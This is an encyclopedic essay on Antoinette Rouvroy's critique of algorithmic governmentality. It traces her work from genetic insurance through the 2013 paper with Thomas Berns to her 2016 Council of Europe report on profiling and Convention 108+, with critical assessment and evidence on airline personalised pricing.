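# Antoinette Rouvroy's critique of "algorithmic governmentality"

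## From genetic tests to automated profiling: how the idea arose, up to 2012

In legal and political philosophy, algorithmic governmentality is a way of governing in which organisations automatically collect and analyse masses of data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns developed the concept together from about 2009, with smart cameras, biometric sensors and marketing databases in mind. On their account, a bank or border agency that governs this way relies on profiles and has little need for a public rule or a conversation with the person at the counter. A profile is a pattern of correlated traits, built from many people's data, that staff or software can apply to one person to predict what that person will do. The bank can then refuse a loan without the applicant having had a chance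 to argue.

Rouvroy came to the subject from genetics. She defended her doctoral thesis in law, *Human genetics and justice*, at the European University Institute in Florence in March 2006. She had also worked at the University of York and at McGill University in Canada. According to the University of Namur's profile *Antoinette Rouvroy*, she has been a researcher of the Belgian research fund FNRS at Namur since 2008, in a centre for information, law and society. The Council of Europe, for which she wrote a report in 2016, dates her interest in law, risk and neoliberal government to 2000. Berns, who teaches political philosophy at the Université libre de Bruxelles, wrote *Gouverner sans gouverner* (2009), a political history of statistics. It goes back to the sixteenth century, when writers were already debating whether a ruler who counted his subjects was a tyrant.

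### Foucault, and the statistics of the average man

Governmentality is the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault's word for ways of steering people's conduct through knowledge and arrangements as well as commands. He developed the idea in lectures in Paris in 1977 and 1978, where he distinguished three forms of power. Law forbids an act and attaches a penalty to it. Discipline drills people in correct conduct, in places such as schools, barracks and prisons, until they watch over themselves. Security regulates the surroundings in which a whole population lives, which Foucault called the milieu, to keep unwanted events within tolerable limits. Theft was one of his examples. A legislator bans it, and a prison tries to reform the thief. An official concerned with security asks how much theft a town usually has, what it costs, and what it would cost to suppress.

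In *Gouverner*, Rouvroy (2009) took from these lectures a broad definition of governing as structuring the field of action open to other people. The definition is broad enough to include parents, factory managers and advertisers, so it lets her treat an insurer or a search engine as a governor in the full sense.

Foucault's concept of security already involved governing through statistics and surroundings, which raises the question of how new algorithmic governmentality is. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l’art de ne pas changer le monde*, an interview about her path, Rouvroy (2016) places it after sovereignty, discipline and "biopower" (power over the life of populations), but says it does not wholly replace them. She argues that it marks a break mostly because it uses a different kind of statistics.

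The older kind of statistics goes back to Adolphe Quetelet, the Belgian astronomer who in 1835 constructed "the average man". Quetelet collected data on many people, from height to crime, and treated the average as a type around which individuals vary. Such figures describe a population, but an official can learn little from them about any one member of it. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, begin by claiming that big data leads away from this average, towards knowledge that seems to capture social reality directly, with no norm in between.

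Rouvroy's other point of comparison is the work of Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian of statistics, who stressed that people must agree on how to make unlike things comparable before they can count them. To calculate an unemployment rate, for example, somebody has to decide whether a person who works four hours a week is unemployed, and unions and ministers can fight over the answer. In *The end(s) of critique*, a chapter that circulated in draft in 2012, Rouvroy (2013) concludes that this kind of quantification fits well with fair procedure because it binds people to a common language that they can also dispute. Data mining, the automated search for correlations in large datasets, often starts without a stated hypothesis, and in her view it removes the need for this negotiation.

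Rouvroy's claim goes too far. Someone has to decide what a fraud-detection program counts as fraud and which past cases it learns from. Rouvroy and Berns conceded in 2009 that the choice of what to predict depends on the application and is a political matter. So the convention survives in these choices, which few people outside the organisation see, and this weaker claim is much easier to defend than Rouvroy's.

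### The insurance argument

Her first book, *Human genes and neoliberal governance* (2008, though her own footnotes sometimes give 2007), grew out of the thesis. It examines the habit of explaining health and character by genes, and how that habit affects the welfare state. According to the summary of the thesis, which Namur lists as *A Critique of Genetic Enlightenment* (2006), supporters and opponents of insurers' use of genetic tests at the time imagined the same future, in which everyone takes tests, the results are good enough to set prices, and private cover replaces public cover. Rouvroy wanted to question that forecast. She argued that genetics and neoliberalism jointly foster the belief that social and economic patterns lie beyond democratic choice, while each individual can and should adapt.

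A hypothetical example shows why prediction threatens insurance. Suppose 100 people buy health cover and 10 of them will each cost 10,000 euros, but nobody knows which 10. The total bill is 100,000 euros, so a pooled premium, leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, is 1,000 euros each. Now suppose a test identifies the 10 without error, and the insurer charges each customer their own expected cost. Ten people pay 10,000 euros each and 90 pay nothing. The ten are then paying their own medical bills in advance, which is no longer insurance.

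The test does not have to be perfect. If it can only place the ten within a group of 20, each member of that group pays 5,000 euros, and the other 80 people have left the pool. Forbidding the insurer to look at the results is not enough if customers remain free to buy or not. People who know they are safe can stay away, and the premium for those who remain climbs towards 10,000. The philosopher Martin O'Neill describes the other half of this problem, which actuaries call adverse selection. People who know their risk is high buy too much cover at too low a price. He notes that compulsory schemes avoid the spiral because low-risk members cannot opt out.

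Rouvroy also concludes in favor of compulsory social insurance. According to a review of her book by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, she wants a bad gene to be treated as bad luck, no more a person's fault than losing a job in a recession. The reviewer objects that in the first half of the book she attacks the dogma that genes will make individual risk predictable, but in the second half she seems to need that dogma to reach her conclusion. The objection is fair, but her argument can still hold as a conditional. If genetic prediction works, private insurance pools collapse and only compulsory ones last, and if it doesn't, insurers have no good reason to price by genes.

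The law article *Genetic Testing and Health Insurance* (2007) similarly argues that spreading unknown risks leads people to share their fates with others, even unwittingly, and that testing could undo this sharing. But in 2012 Van Hoyweghen and Rebert, in *Your genes in insurance*, traced how European regulation of life insurance had come to treat genes as a ground for including people as well as for excluding them. Prediction therefore does not break up a risk pool by itself, because legislators decide whether insurers may act on it. This fits the book, which criticises a political programme, better than it fits the later theory, in which the technique itself appears to push politics aside.

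Rouvroy applied the insurance argument to big data almost unchanged. In the 2016 interview she says that it would become possible to assign each person a "real cost" in advance, without first sorting people into risk classes, and that competing individuals could then do without any system of solidarity. She is right to state the first claim in the conditional, because unless prediction is perfect, a person's "real cost" is still an average over people with similar data.

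### From the genome to the sensor

At Namur, Rouvroy took part in European research projects from 2007. One of them, MIAUCE, developed cameras and software to observe people for security, marketing and entertainment. *Gouverner*, her article of October 2009, came directly out of this work and lists related inventions: sensors to pick out suspicious movements and facial expressions, devices to monitor fatigue and stress at work or at school, and a Microsoft patent application for a system that would inform employers about their employees' stress and motivation. She saw two unspoken assumptions behind all of them, that the body does not lie, whereas people do, and that with enough data one can predict anything without needing to understand causes. An authority that believes both will secure the places where trouble might occur without addressing the reasons for it.

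In a footnote to *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique*, Rouvroy and Berns (2010) explicitly compare the database to the genome as enthusiasts described it, a "memory of the future" that seems all the more reliable because the ordinary senses cannot perceive it.

The name took some time to settle. It was in use by 2009 at the latest. In *Le corps statistique* ("the statistical body"), Rouvroy and Berns (2009) first write of a "statistical – or algorithmic" governmentality and later use *gouvernementalité algorithmique* by itself. Rouvroy's October article cites that essay but uses only the term statistical governmentality. In the 2010 text, the new term names what the authors set out to describe, although "statistical government" appears on many of its pages.

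Foucault's discipline works on people until they fit a norm. Rouvroy and Berns argue that profiling reverses this relation, because systems record every act, regular or not, and adjust the norm with each record, so no one has to become docile. The governing body deals with what the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze had in 1990 called the "dividual", a bundle of separate data fragments with no inner life or biography, rather than with whole persons. Its characteristic method is pre-emption, which means acting now as if a predicted event had already happened.

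The reversal is the boldest idea in these early texts, but their own evidence does not fully support it. *Le corps statistique* also describes effects that are much closer to discipline than the theory allows: recommendations reinforce people's past tastes, and users of Facebook and Twitter grow attached to their profiles and absorb the network's norms.

If this description is right, people lose three capacities that Rouvroy and Berns call "meta-rights", which law has always presupposed without writing them down: to forget and have others forget, to disobey, and to account for oneself. A speed limit illustrates the last two. A driver can break it, receive a fine, and tell a judge that the passenger was dying. The judge may accept the excuse, or the case may show that the limit is a bad one. If the car cannot exceed the limit, there is no offence to excuse, no judge to hear the case, and no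 public dispute about the rule. Total recording similarly undermines forgetting, because an old act stays available for building the next profile. Rouvroy and Berns ask for democratic guarantees over how unbreakable rules are made, especially because nobody can break them, but they do not say that such rules are always illegitimate.

### Data behaviourism against due process

Rouvroy next turned from systems that watch people to autonomic computing, the design of computer systems that configure and repair themselves without an operator. In such a setting, rooms and screens adjust to their users before anyone asks. Hildebrandt and Rouvroy (2011), in *Law, human agency and autonomic computing*, brought together philosophers of law and of technology to discuss autonomic computing. In her own chapter, *Technology, virtuality and utopia* (2011), which the 2009 essay cites as forthcoming, Rouvroy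 argues that such systems put at risk the "virtual" side of the self, meaning what a person might still do or become. She holds that political life depends on this as much as private life does.

*The end(s) of critique* calls the underlying way of knowing "data behaviourism", which means predicting conduct from data traces without asking about causes, motives or intentions. Rouvroy contrasts it with due process, the guarantee that people can hear the case against them and answer it before a decision is made. She applies the idea beyond the courts, to laboratory experiments for example, where a claim is exposed to something that could refute it. She argues that profiles escape such tests because every outcome, whether or not it fits the profile, goes back into the database and improves the model.

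Rouvroy grants that operators check whether their systems work, but she regards this as a test of whether they run smoothly, carried out on data rather than on the world. She has a point about pre-emption, since guards who turn away a suspected attacker will never learn whether the suspicion was true. In a note, she also claims that the share of such false alarms is impossible to assess, but this holds only in cases like that one. A lender, for example, can grant a random sample of the loans that its model would refuse and count how many borrowers repay.

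Early in the chapter, Rouvroy sets aside the question of whether "it works or not" and asks what people stop doing once they rely on predictions. Improvements in the technology therefore don't weaken her argument. Setting accuracy aside is also a weakness, however, because much of the harm that a profile does to a person depends on how often it is wrong.

Rouvroy defends law on unusual grounds, praising what reformers complain about. Courts are slow, they act after the fact, and people disobey the law. She thinks these delays and failures make room for subjectivation, the process by which someone becomes a subject able to give an account of themselves, to object and to change. She borrows Jeremy Bentham's picture of a law as a command with an inducement attached, and observes that a threat of punishment leaves the ability to disobey intact, whereas altering the environment to make the act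 impracticable does not.

Rouvroy calls the free and rational individual of liberal theory a useful fiction, necessary to law, and says there was never anything there to be nostalgic about. Her argument does not depend on believing in such an individual. Following the American philosopher Judith Butler, she thinks that people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, even if the account is false, as when a defendant invents a motive but still has to speak as the person who did the deed.

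## The 2013 paper: governing through profiles instead of persons

Rouvroy and Berns gave the theory its fullest statement in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), an article in the French journal *Réseaux*. They describe algorithmic governmentality as an "(a)normative or (a)political rationality". The bracketed letters are deliberately ambiguous. People who govern this way favour some conduct over other conduct, as all governors do, but their norms seem to come from the data without anyone having decided on them.

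The authors divide the process into three stages: collecting data, mining them for correlations and acting on conduct. In practice the stages overlap, which makes them more effective because every action produces new data. At each stage, they argue, the organisation does not need the person to consent, explain or answer back.

### Collecting, mining, acting

Organisations collect data by default. Governments store it for security and budgeting, companies for marketing and stock control, and scientists for research, while individuals post a good deal themselves. Often nobody knows at the time how the data will be used once combined with other data, so people can't really consent to that use. Nobody steals the data either, so there is no victim of theft who could protest. Berns and Frémineur (2018) later explained in *Le reste de la transparence* that giving and stealing both presuppose that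 consent was possible, whereas people just leave these traces behind. Each trace is also so trivial, and so far removed from its context, that it seems unable to mislead.

Software then searches the stored data for correlations. Traditional statisticians started from a hypothesis, such as that smokers fall ill more often, and tested it. According to the 2013 paper, data mining needs no prior hypothesis because machine learning generates hypotheses from the data. The paper does not object to correlations as such, but it asks people to keep doubting them, distinguish them from causes, watch for self-fulfilling predictions, and not make decisions about anyone based on correlations alone.

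As with fraud detection, though, people have to make choices before the software can find anything. Suppose an airline wants to find "captive" travellers, who will pay more because they have to fly. An analyst must decide what counts as captive, such as buying after a price rise or buying within an hour of the first search. These two definitions pick out different people. The analyst also decides which data might be relevant and how much worse it is to lose a customer than to undercharge one. Somebody must choose the variables and a measure of similarity even when the software only sorts customers into clusters and predicts no outcome. All these choices involve guesses about why people pay. The real but smaller change is that the analyst no longer has to guess in advance which particular trait will matter.

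Berns later came close to conceding this. In the 2018 article, he and Salomé Frémineur write only that people experience this knowledge *as if* it could do without hypotheses, and they complain in a footnote that the conventions behind the data are never opened to debate.

Banks and hospitals apply profiles to individuals to grant credit, decide on surgery, price insurance or suggest a purchase. People can usually see information about themselves, such as their own late payments, but they usually cannot see the patterns behind the profiles applied to them, for instance that customers with a certain mix of purchases tend to pay late. These institutions also have less and less need to give orders, because they can rearrange people's surroundings, above all online, until disobedience becomes improbable.

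A profile that combines enough traits appears to treat everyone alike, the businessman and the cleaner, the Sikh and the Icelander, without sorting them into the usual social categories. Rouvroy and Berns say only that this appears democratic. Their caution is justified, because a model with no data on religion can still use postcodes or diets that correlate with it.

### The statistical double

The authors call the profiles attached to one person a statistical double. They quote Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said that the company knew "roughly who you are", and they answer that what someone is roughly is no longer that person. They worry less about the usual privacy complaint, that companies take something private from people, than about people having no relation with their doubles, even though an insurer or a border agency can act on the double alone.

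Older ways of governing gave people something to accept or resist. A penitent who confesses examines his soul and commits himself to being what he says he is. Law produces citizens who care about equality and a fair hearing. Even Quetelet's average man was so plainly an average that anyone could define themselves against him. People never see their statistical double, which changes with every click, so it gives them nothing to accept or resist.

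In a footnote, Rouvroy and Berns consider the Quantified Self movement, whose members record their own sleep, steps or heart rate, as a possible exception. They set it aside because these people knowingly use the technology on themselves and know the norm they are aiming at. Credit scores are a harder case for the theory. Americans can look up their scores, and many pay down a credit card to raise them, so they have a relation with their statistical double, often an anxious one. How detached the double is depends partly on whether organisations show people their profiles, which legislators can change.

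The authors think it is just as wrong to say that data networks dissolve the individual as to say that personalisation puts the individual at the centre of everything. They observe that social networks produce "hyper-subjects", people for whom creating a self has become a reason for living, and that a smart environment may free its users' minds for better choices by sparing them trivial ones. People keep their understanding and their will, but those who govern them now deal mainly with their profiles. On this account, people have fewer occasions to become subjects, because they less often have to explain themselves, hesitate or refuse.

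"Rarer" is a claim about quantity, but the paper contains no counts. Testing the claim would mean finding out how many loan applicants spoke to a loan officer before automated scoring, how many do now, and how often the conversation changed the decision.

Rouvroy and Berns also don't think that machines govern by themselves. They grant that even very autonomous systems depend on their initial design and carry their designers' expectations, conscious or not. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with their talk of knowledge without hypotheses.

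### Law and profile

Legislators state a legal rule in words, in public, before anyone acts on it. People can still break it, as they can a speed limit, and Berns and Frémineur add that legislators foresee this, since they attach a sanction. By contrast, nobody states a statistical norm beforehand. It shifts with the conduct it measures, and the 2013 paper concludes that it seems to make disobedience impossible. Courts deal mostly with offences already committed or damage already caused, while profiling concerns what people are likely to do.

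A welfare office that wants to stop fraud can publish a rule that claimants must report a new partner within a month. A claimant can break the rule, argue that a friend staying with her is not a partner, or campaign to change it. The office can instead send inspectors to claimants whose water use and changes of address resemble those of past fraudsters. Nobody has told these claimants how much water to use, so they have no rule to obey. If one of them objects that she has done nothing wrong, the office can accept this and still inspect her.

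Timing is the weaker part of the contrast. Legislators also act in advance, for instance when they require a driving test of people who have never caused an accident. The test is tolerable because its requirements are public and a candidate can take it again. The argument therefore depends mostly on publicity, and profiling need not be secret. A lender could publish its scoring formula, and people have since challenged profiling systems in court. But a formula with ten thousand terms would give people little they could argue about, even if it were published.

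Rouvroy and Berns also suggest that people might not object at all, because organisations present the profile as what each person already is. Refusing to be governed by it could then come to mean refusing oneself.

### The ticket to Pisa

The paper's one worked example is an air ticket. You look up a flight from Brussels to Pisa that leaves in three days, and the website of an unnamed airline shows a price of 180 euros. You search elsewhere for half an hour, find nothing cheaper and return to the site, where the price is now 230 euros. According to the paper, the site has given you the profile of a "captive traveller" because of your browsing and your departure date. If you switch to another computer with a different IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), you see 180 euros again. The airline expects the increase to alarm you into buying at once. The paper argues that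 this gets you to act before you have formed a desire.

They give no date, source or record of the searches. The same story was circulating at the time as "IP tracking". According to a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *IP tracking French authorities investigate pricing by travel websites*, Françoise Castex, a member of the European Parliament, had taken it to the European Commission in January 2013.

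*Crying Wolf?*, by Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues, looked for price discrimination on the websites of 25 airlines. From 15 January to 5 February 2014, the team's software posed as 66 different customers, twice a day, from New York and from Leuven in Belgium, and made more than 130,000 searches. The customers differed in device and browser, in whether they accepted cookies (small files by which a site recognises a returning visitor), and in their browsing history, which suggested an interest in luxury goods, discounts or comparing flights. The team expected to find price discrimination but found no evidence that it was systematic.

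The price differences they did see had more ordinary causes. Ryanair once showed some customers a higher price than others, but all the higher prices came before all the lower ones, so the fare had most likely dropped partway through the run. KLM flights disappeared and reappeared between searches about a minute apart. American Airlines charged about 19% more on its site for Argentina, where the government had imposed a 20% tax on card purchases. Travel companies also store prices to save time and money, so the fare on the screen may be out of date.

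The experiment left two parts of the Pisa story untested. The flights left six to nine weeks after the searches, so no customer appeared to need to travel in three days. All the customers in one city also shared an IP address, so a mark-up tied to that address would have raised all their prices, and the comparison would have missed it. French regulators did look for that kind of mark-up. *IP Tracking* (2014), a press release from the consumer protection authority DGCCRF, reports that joint checks with the data protection authority CNIL found no site that varied its prices by IP address, though they did find other practices. In *Price discrimination in online airline tickets based on customer profiling?*, Schrader (2013) followed four European carriers for a month and found no pricing by customer profile.

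These tests cannot prove that no airline ever did it. But if a fare rises by 50 euros three days before departure, it is more likely that the cheap fare has sold out. Another computer could still show 180 because the stored price is out of date.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that airlines can now tailor both the flights and the prices they offer one person, using the frequent flyer number that a booking request can carry. In July 2025, Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025) put the share of Delta's fares set by AI at about 3%, triple the share nine months earlier. Delta's president had told investors that there would eventually be a price available "to you, the individual". TravelAwaits' *Is Delta using AI to charge customers individual prices* (2026) recounts that in August the airline assured three US senators that it had never used, and did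 not plan, any fare product that targets customers with individualised prices based on personal data. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the president was speaking loosely about software that sets prices by seat rather than by buyer.

Airlines use AI software of that kind to reprice seats in real time, which squeezes out bargain fares on busy routes, according to *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026). This is dynamic pricing, in which everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same fare, whereas personalised pricing shows people different fares for the same seat at the same moment. *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the head of the US airline lobby told Congress in June 2026 that he supported a ban on personalised pricing, but insisted that no airline practised it.

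By October the US Federal Trade Commission was nonetheless looking into the matter, according to Cudahy (2026) in *Are airlines really using 'personalized' pricing for flights?*. It demanded pricing data from Delta, United and JetBlue, but the inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, according to Airways Magazine's *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue*. More than a decade after the paper, airlines are still only suspected of using personalized pricing on captive travellers.

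Even with better evidence, the example would have a weakness. A fare that jumps while people hesitate rushes them into buying, leaving less time for the reflection that Rouvroy and Berns care about, whether or not the airline has profiled them. Ordinary dynamic pricing does this to everyone.

### False alarms

The 2013 paper also claims that in systems meant to prevent fraud, crime or terrorism, nobody will ever treat false positives as failures. It argues that such systems screen rather than diagnose, so the aim is to catch every true case, whatever the rate of false alarms.

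Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass through an airport, and 100 of them are real suspects. The software detects 99% of the suspects and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 suspects and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent travellers. Guards stop all 10,098 of these people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is a suspect.

If each check takes half an hour, the guards spend about 5,000 hours, nearly all of it on innocent people, and their managers will notice. An agency that wanted to miss nobody would stop all million travellers, and then it would not need the software. Every operator has to set a threshold, which means giving some weight to avoiding false alarms. Doctors who run screening programmes follow a positive result with a more precise test for much the same reason.

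The core of the paper's claim, about who bears the harm, is sound. The agency counts its guards' hours, but no one's budget includes the harm to a traveller who misses her sister's wedding unless a law or a court requires it.

The claim also conflicts with the paper's idea that every failure improves the model. A false alarm can improve the model only if somebody has recorded it as false.

### Why governing relations frees no one

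Rouvroy and Berns argue that this way of governing acts on relations rather than persons. A piece of data links a card to a shop at a certain hour. A correlation connects such links, for instance late-night purchases with missed payments. The bank then changes the cardholder's links with her surroundings, such as what a loan costs her or what appears on her screen.

Readers of Gilbert Simondon, or of Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, might welcome data mining, because it can look like their ideas put into practice. It starts from relations, has no centre and no longer treats the average man as the standard. Simondon argued that relations come first and that individuals take shape within them, the "I" and the "we" together. He thought it a mistake to begin with finished individuals and then ask how they relate. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari contrasted the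 tree, with its trunk and branches, with the rhizome, a root network like that of ginger, in which any point can connect to any other. They used the image to oppose hierarchy.

The authors think the resemblance is superficial, because profiling leaves out what Simondon called *disparation*, a term from the study of vision. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the brain resolves the mismatch by seeing depth. Two identical images would give a flat picture. On this view, something new can likewise arise between people only if they do not already fit together. *Algorithmic Governmentality and the End(s) of Critique*, the abstract of a talk (Rouvroy, 2013), repeats that becoming requires disparities and that personalisation continuously stifles them.

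Colleagues who share one radio have to put up with each other's music. They quarrel about it, and now and then one of them comes to like a song she would never have chosen. If they each have headphones and a personal playlist instead, every listener is still connected to many songs and to the data of similar listeners, but these connections all lead back to her own presumed tastes, and none confronts her with another person. The software offers her songs before she wishes for them, which helps to form her wishes, and it is designed to leave out whatever it could not predict. Rouvroy and Berns accept that the playlist liberates her in a way, because it frees her from the taste of the majority. They deny that this is freedom in the strong sense, because it serves no project and leads to no change in who she is.

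Rouvroy and Berns say that profiling "monadologises" relations, after Leibniz's monad, a self-contained unit. Berns puts this more simply in a later paper, *Not individuals, Relations*, saying that relations, once turned into objects, become individual statuses that a machine can repeat. For example, a record that two friends bought the same three books stays the same even if they fall out and make up.

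Simondon's philosophy cannot settle the empirical question of how far personalised systems shut out surprise. Rouvroy and Berns cite the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's fears about the loss of shared experience, but offer no measurements. A music company also has a commercial reason to recommend unfamiliar music, because bored listeners leave.

Rouvroy and Berns reach a different political conclusion from many defenders of privacy. They do not want to give people private control over "their" data, an approach they call possessive individualism and consider both ineffective and ill-founded. It may be ineffective because a person can be profiled using other people's data. If a woman refuses all tracking, an insurer with records on 50,000 other drivers can still use them to set her premium from her age, car and postcode, and she has no right to withhold those records. Rouvroy and Berns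 also note that profiling can work with anonymous data, which European data protection law did not cover.

Rouvroy and Berns want to protect "the common" instead, the space between people where they appear before one another and have to speak because they differ. The argument over whether four hours' work a week counts as unemployment takes place there. They admit that they have not resolved the questions they raise, and they name no institution that would guard this space. Their aim still affects which measures would help. A right to delete one's own record would do little for the common. Requiring banks to defend their scoring criteria before borrowers' representatives would do more, because it would give people something to argue about together.

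## What the theory asks of the law: the 2016 Council of Europe report and later rules

In January 2016 Rouvroy had a chance to turn her theory into treaty language. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was revising Convention 108, its 1981 data protection treaty, and the treaty's committee wanted to know how the text would handle big data. *Of Data and Men* (Rouvroy, 2016) spends about half its length on how profiling works and half on the draft treaty, with her own amendments set apart in boxes. The report came late, about six years into the revision and five months before negotiators settled the text, according to de Terwangne (2022), in *Privacy and data protection in Europe*.

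### Data without a person, discrimination without a group

Data protection law covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Organisations can therefore try to escape it by removing names from their records, but Rouvroy doubts that this protects anyone. She cites MIT researchers who studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, using records without names or card numbers. Four random pieces of information about each person were enough to pick out 90% of them.

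Her deeper objection would hold even if no one could ever be identified. She and Berns had already argued that an insurer can profile a customer from other people's anonymous records. For this purpose, she writes, "our neighbours' data are as good as our own".

Rouvroy considers treating anonymous data as personal whenever their use could affect someone's economic opportunities. She sees practical obstacles, because it is hard to tell when an anonymous record begins to contribute to a profile, or whose record it is. Giving people rights over their neighbours' data would be worse, since several people could then claim the same information as theirs. She settles for requiring organisations to assess the risk of re-identification before they anonymise data, tell people the result and repeat the assessment. She also suggests that regulators should approve anonymised databases built for this kind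 of analysis. All but the last of these measures address re-identification, which she considers the smaller problem.

The gap in the law is also narrower than Rouvroy implies. When the insurer applies its profile to a named customer, it is handling that customer's personal data, so data protection law applies. The law may not cover the earlier stage, in which the insurer builds the profile from other people's anonymous records.

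Discrimination law has a similar difficulty with groups. EU directives forbid unequal treatment on listed grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. People usually know they belong to these groups and can organise around them, but clustering software forms groups that nobody has noticed before. Rouvroy mentions call centres whose recruitment software may favour applicants with accounts on two social networks over those with one or three, because the number happens to predict good performance. An applicant with three accounts will not learn why he got no interview, and is unlikely to find an organisation that represents people in his position.

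Profiling can also harm groups that have long faced discrimination. If employers in a region have promoted few women, software trained on their records will predict that women do less well at work, and its advice to managers will reflect that prediction. The managers may have bought the software to keep their own prejudices out of the decision. Rouvroy points out that the earlier discrimination then looks like a neutral fact.

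European law goes further here than her contrast between clusters and categories suggests. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The rule about social networks could be unlawful if it excluded many more women than men. A woman's main problem would be proving this while the software remained secret. Discrimination law offers little to the man with three accounts, who objects that the rule is arbitrary.

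### How a recommendation comes to bind

The draft treaty gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on" automated processing without having their views considered. An organisation can argue that such a rule does not apply if an official signs each decision, but Rouvroy argues that the official may have little real freedom to disagree.

Sometimes the equipment removes the option of doing nothing. Rouvroy imagines an airport system that detects suspicious behaviour and immediately stops the lifts and escalators and closes the doors. Even guards who think the alarm is false then have to act, because the airport is already closed.

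More often the pressure comes from the workplace. A caseworker whose software recommends refusing a benefit can accept the recommendation in a minute. To grant the benefit, she has to study the file, which lowers her productivity, and take personal responsibility for the outcome. If the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, she will have to explain herself, whereas a colleague who followed the software can blame it. Her managers will also expect an argument as quantifiable as the prediction, so a wish to be generous to someone in a hard situation will not count. After years of following the recommendations, she may no longer be able to judge a case without them. Rouvroy calls this loss of skill "proletarisation", a term she borrows from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler.

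This account of the incentives is convincing, but Rouvroy gives no figures on how often officials overrule their software, saying only that they "probably" follow it in most cases. The rate must vary between workplaces. A manager who checks a sample of the accepted recommendations, and asks for reasons for those too, would remove much of the asymmetry.

### Reasons instead of reasoning

The draft's main remedy, Article 8(c), let people obtain "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when an organisation applied the results to them. Rouvroy accepts that this would make individuals and organisations more equal, but calls it "unrealistic" and "deeply paradoxical" for self-learning systems.

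It is unrealistic, she argues, because a system that learns without a hypothesis has none to pass on to the person concerned, and its operations do not translate into a story. She bases the paradox on the work of the American scholar David Golumbia, who argues that computers "perceive" in ways unrelated to human perception. Demanding that people see this process means demanding that something be visible and invisible at once. Even a successful explanation would not satisfy her unless people could also learn where the data came from, which sensors recorded them and how they were cleaned.

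Her argument treats very different systems alike. One example in the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), a later report for the same committee, is a formula that an estate agent might use to predict prices. It multiplies the floor area, the number of bedrooms and a few other features by fixed weights and adds the results. Anyone can see from the weights how it reaches a price. Another example is an image-recognition network with 23,885,392 parameters, and a person would learn nothing from reading them. Rouvroy's objection fits the network much better than the formula, and many credit scores are closer to the formula.

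The paradox is weaker still, because an explanation has to connect the result with things the listener understands, and it can do that without reproducing the process. A doctor, for example, can explain why a blood test points to anaemia without perceiving what the laboratory machine detects.

Rouvroy wanted people to obtain "knowledge of the reasons given, in view of his or her specific circumstances", for a decision based on automated processing, rather than the reasoning behind the processing. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who missed four payments. Her score is based on the fact that people with four missed payments often default, but she missed them during chemotherapy and has been back at work for a year. Under Rouvroy's wording, the bank would have to say why it is refusing her in that situation, not just repeat the profile. Somebody at the bank would then have to take responsibility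 for an answer she could challenge.

Rouvroy's amendment follows from her view that law depends on people being able to account for themselves. The draft already required organisations to consider a person's views, but she expected those views to carry little weight against a result that looks objective. Her amendment shifts the duty to the organisation, which has to explain itself.

But reasons cannot fully replace an explanation of the system. If the banker relied on the score, an honest statement of reasons has to include it, and the applicant will want to know what produced it. If the banker leaves it out, the reasons may have been made up afterwards to fit a decision that the software had in effect already determined. Nobody could tell whether this had happened without knowing something about how the score works. Her proposal is therefore stronger as an addition to the right in the draft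 than as a substitute for it.

Rouvroy proposed reversing the burden of proof for discrimination. Those who use an algorithmic system should have to show that it has no discriminatory effects when people suspect indirect discrimination or the system is too opaque for them to check. Her treaty wording is broader. It would require organisations to demonstrate this to the supervisory authority, and it does not mention suspicion. She tied the duty to Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, whose list of forbidden grounds ends with "other status" and is therefore more open than the EU's list. But it was unclear how far Article 14 applies between private parties, and she made both amendments conditional on resolving that doubt.

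### What the Council of Europe adopted

The committee issued its *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* in 2017, and the Council of Europe's ministers adopted the revised treaty, *Convention 108+*, in May 2018.

| Subject | Rouvroy, 2016 | Council of Europe guidelines, 2017 | Council of Europe treaty, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons for the decision in view of the person's circumstances | The "reasoning" and its consequences, from a human decision-maker on request | The "reasoning", as in the draft (now Article 9(1)(c)) |
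| Discrimination | Organisations must show that there are no discriminatory effects | They should show this where there are signs of discrimination | No such duty; a general one to assess and reduce risks to rights (Article 10(2)) |
| Anonymised data | Assess the risk of re-identification, inform people, review regularly | Assess it, show that the method is adequate, review regularly | No specific article |

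On explanation, both texts kept the word that Rouvroy wanted to replace. The guidelines advise against decisions based on information taken out of context, which resembles her concern with circumstances. But they refer to circumstances "concerning the data", which is narrower than the circumstances of a person's life.

The guidelines also recommend that a human decision-maker should be free to depart from a recommendation "on the basis of reasonable arguments". This addresses only part of the caseworker's problem, because she still needs arguments to disagree with the software but not to agree with it.

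The evidence doesn't show that Rouvroy influenced the guidelines on the burden of proof, although her report and the guidelines overlap there. Alessandro Mantelero, the Italian law professor who drafted the guidelines, had commented on part of her report, and she thanks him in it, but the guidelines do not mention her. Their wording is closer to EU equality law, which since the Race Equality Directive of 2000 has required defendants to disprove discrimination once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it.

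A footnote in the guidelines comes closest to closing the gap over profiles. It treats as personal data any information used to single people out in order to make decisions about them based on group profiles. This covers an insurer's use of a profile on a customer, but still not the anonymous records used to build the profile. Germany and Ireland objected to the guidelines, although they are only recommendations.

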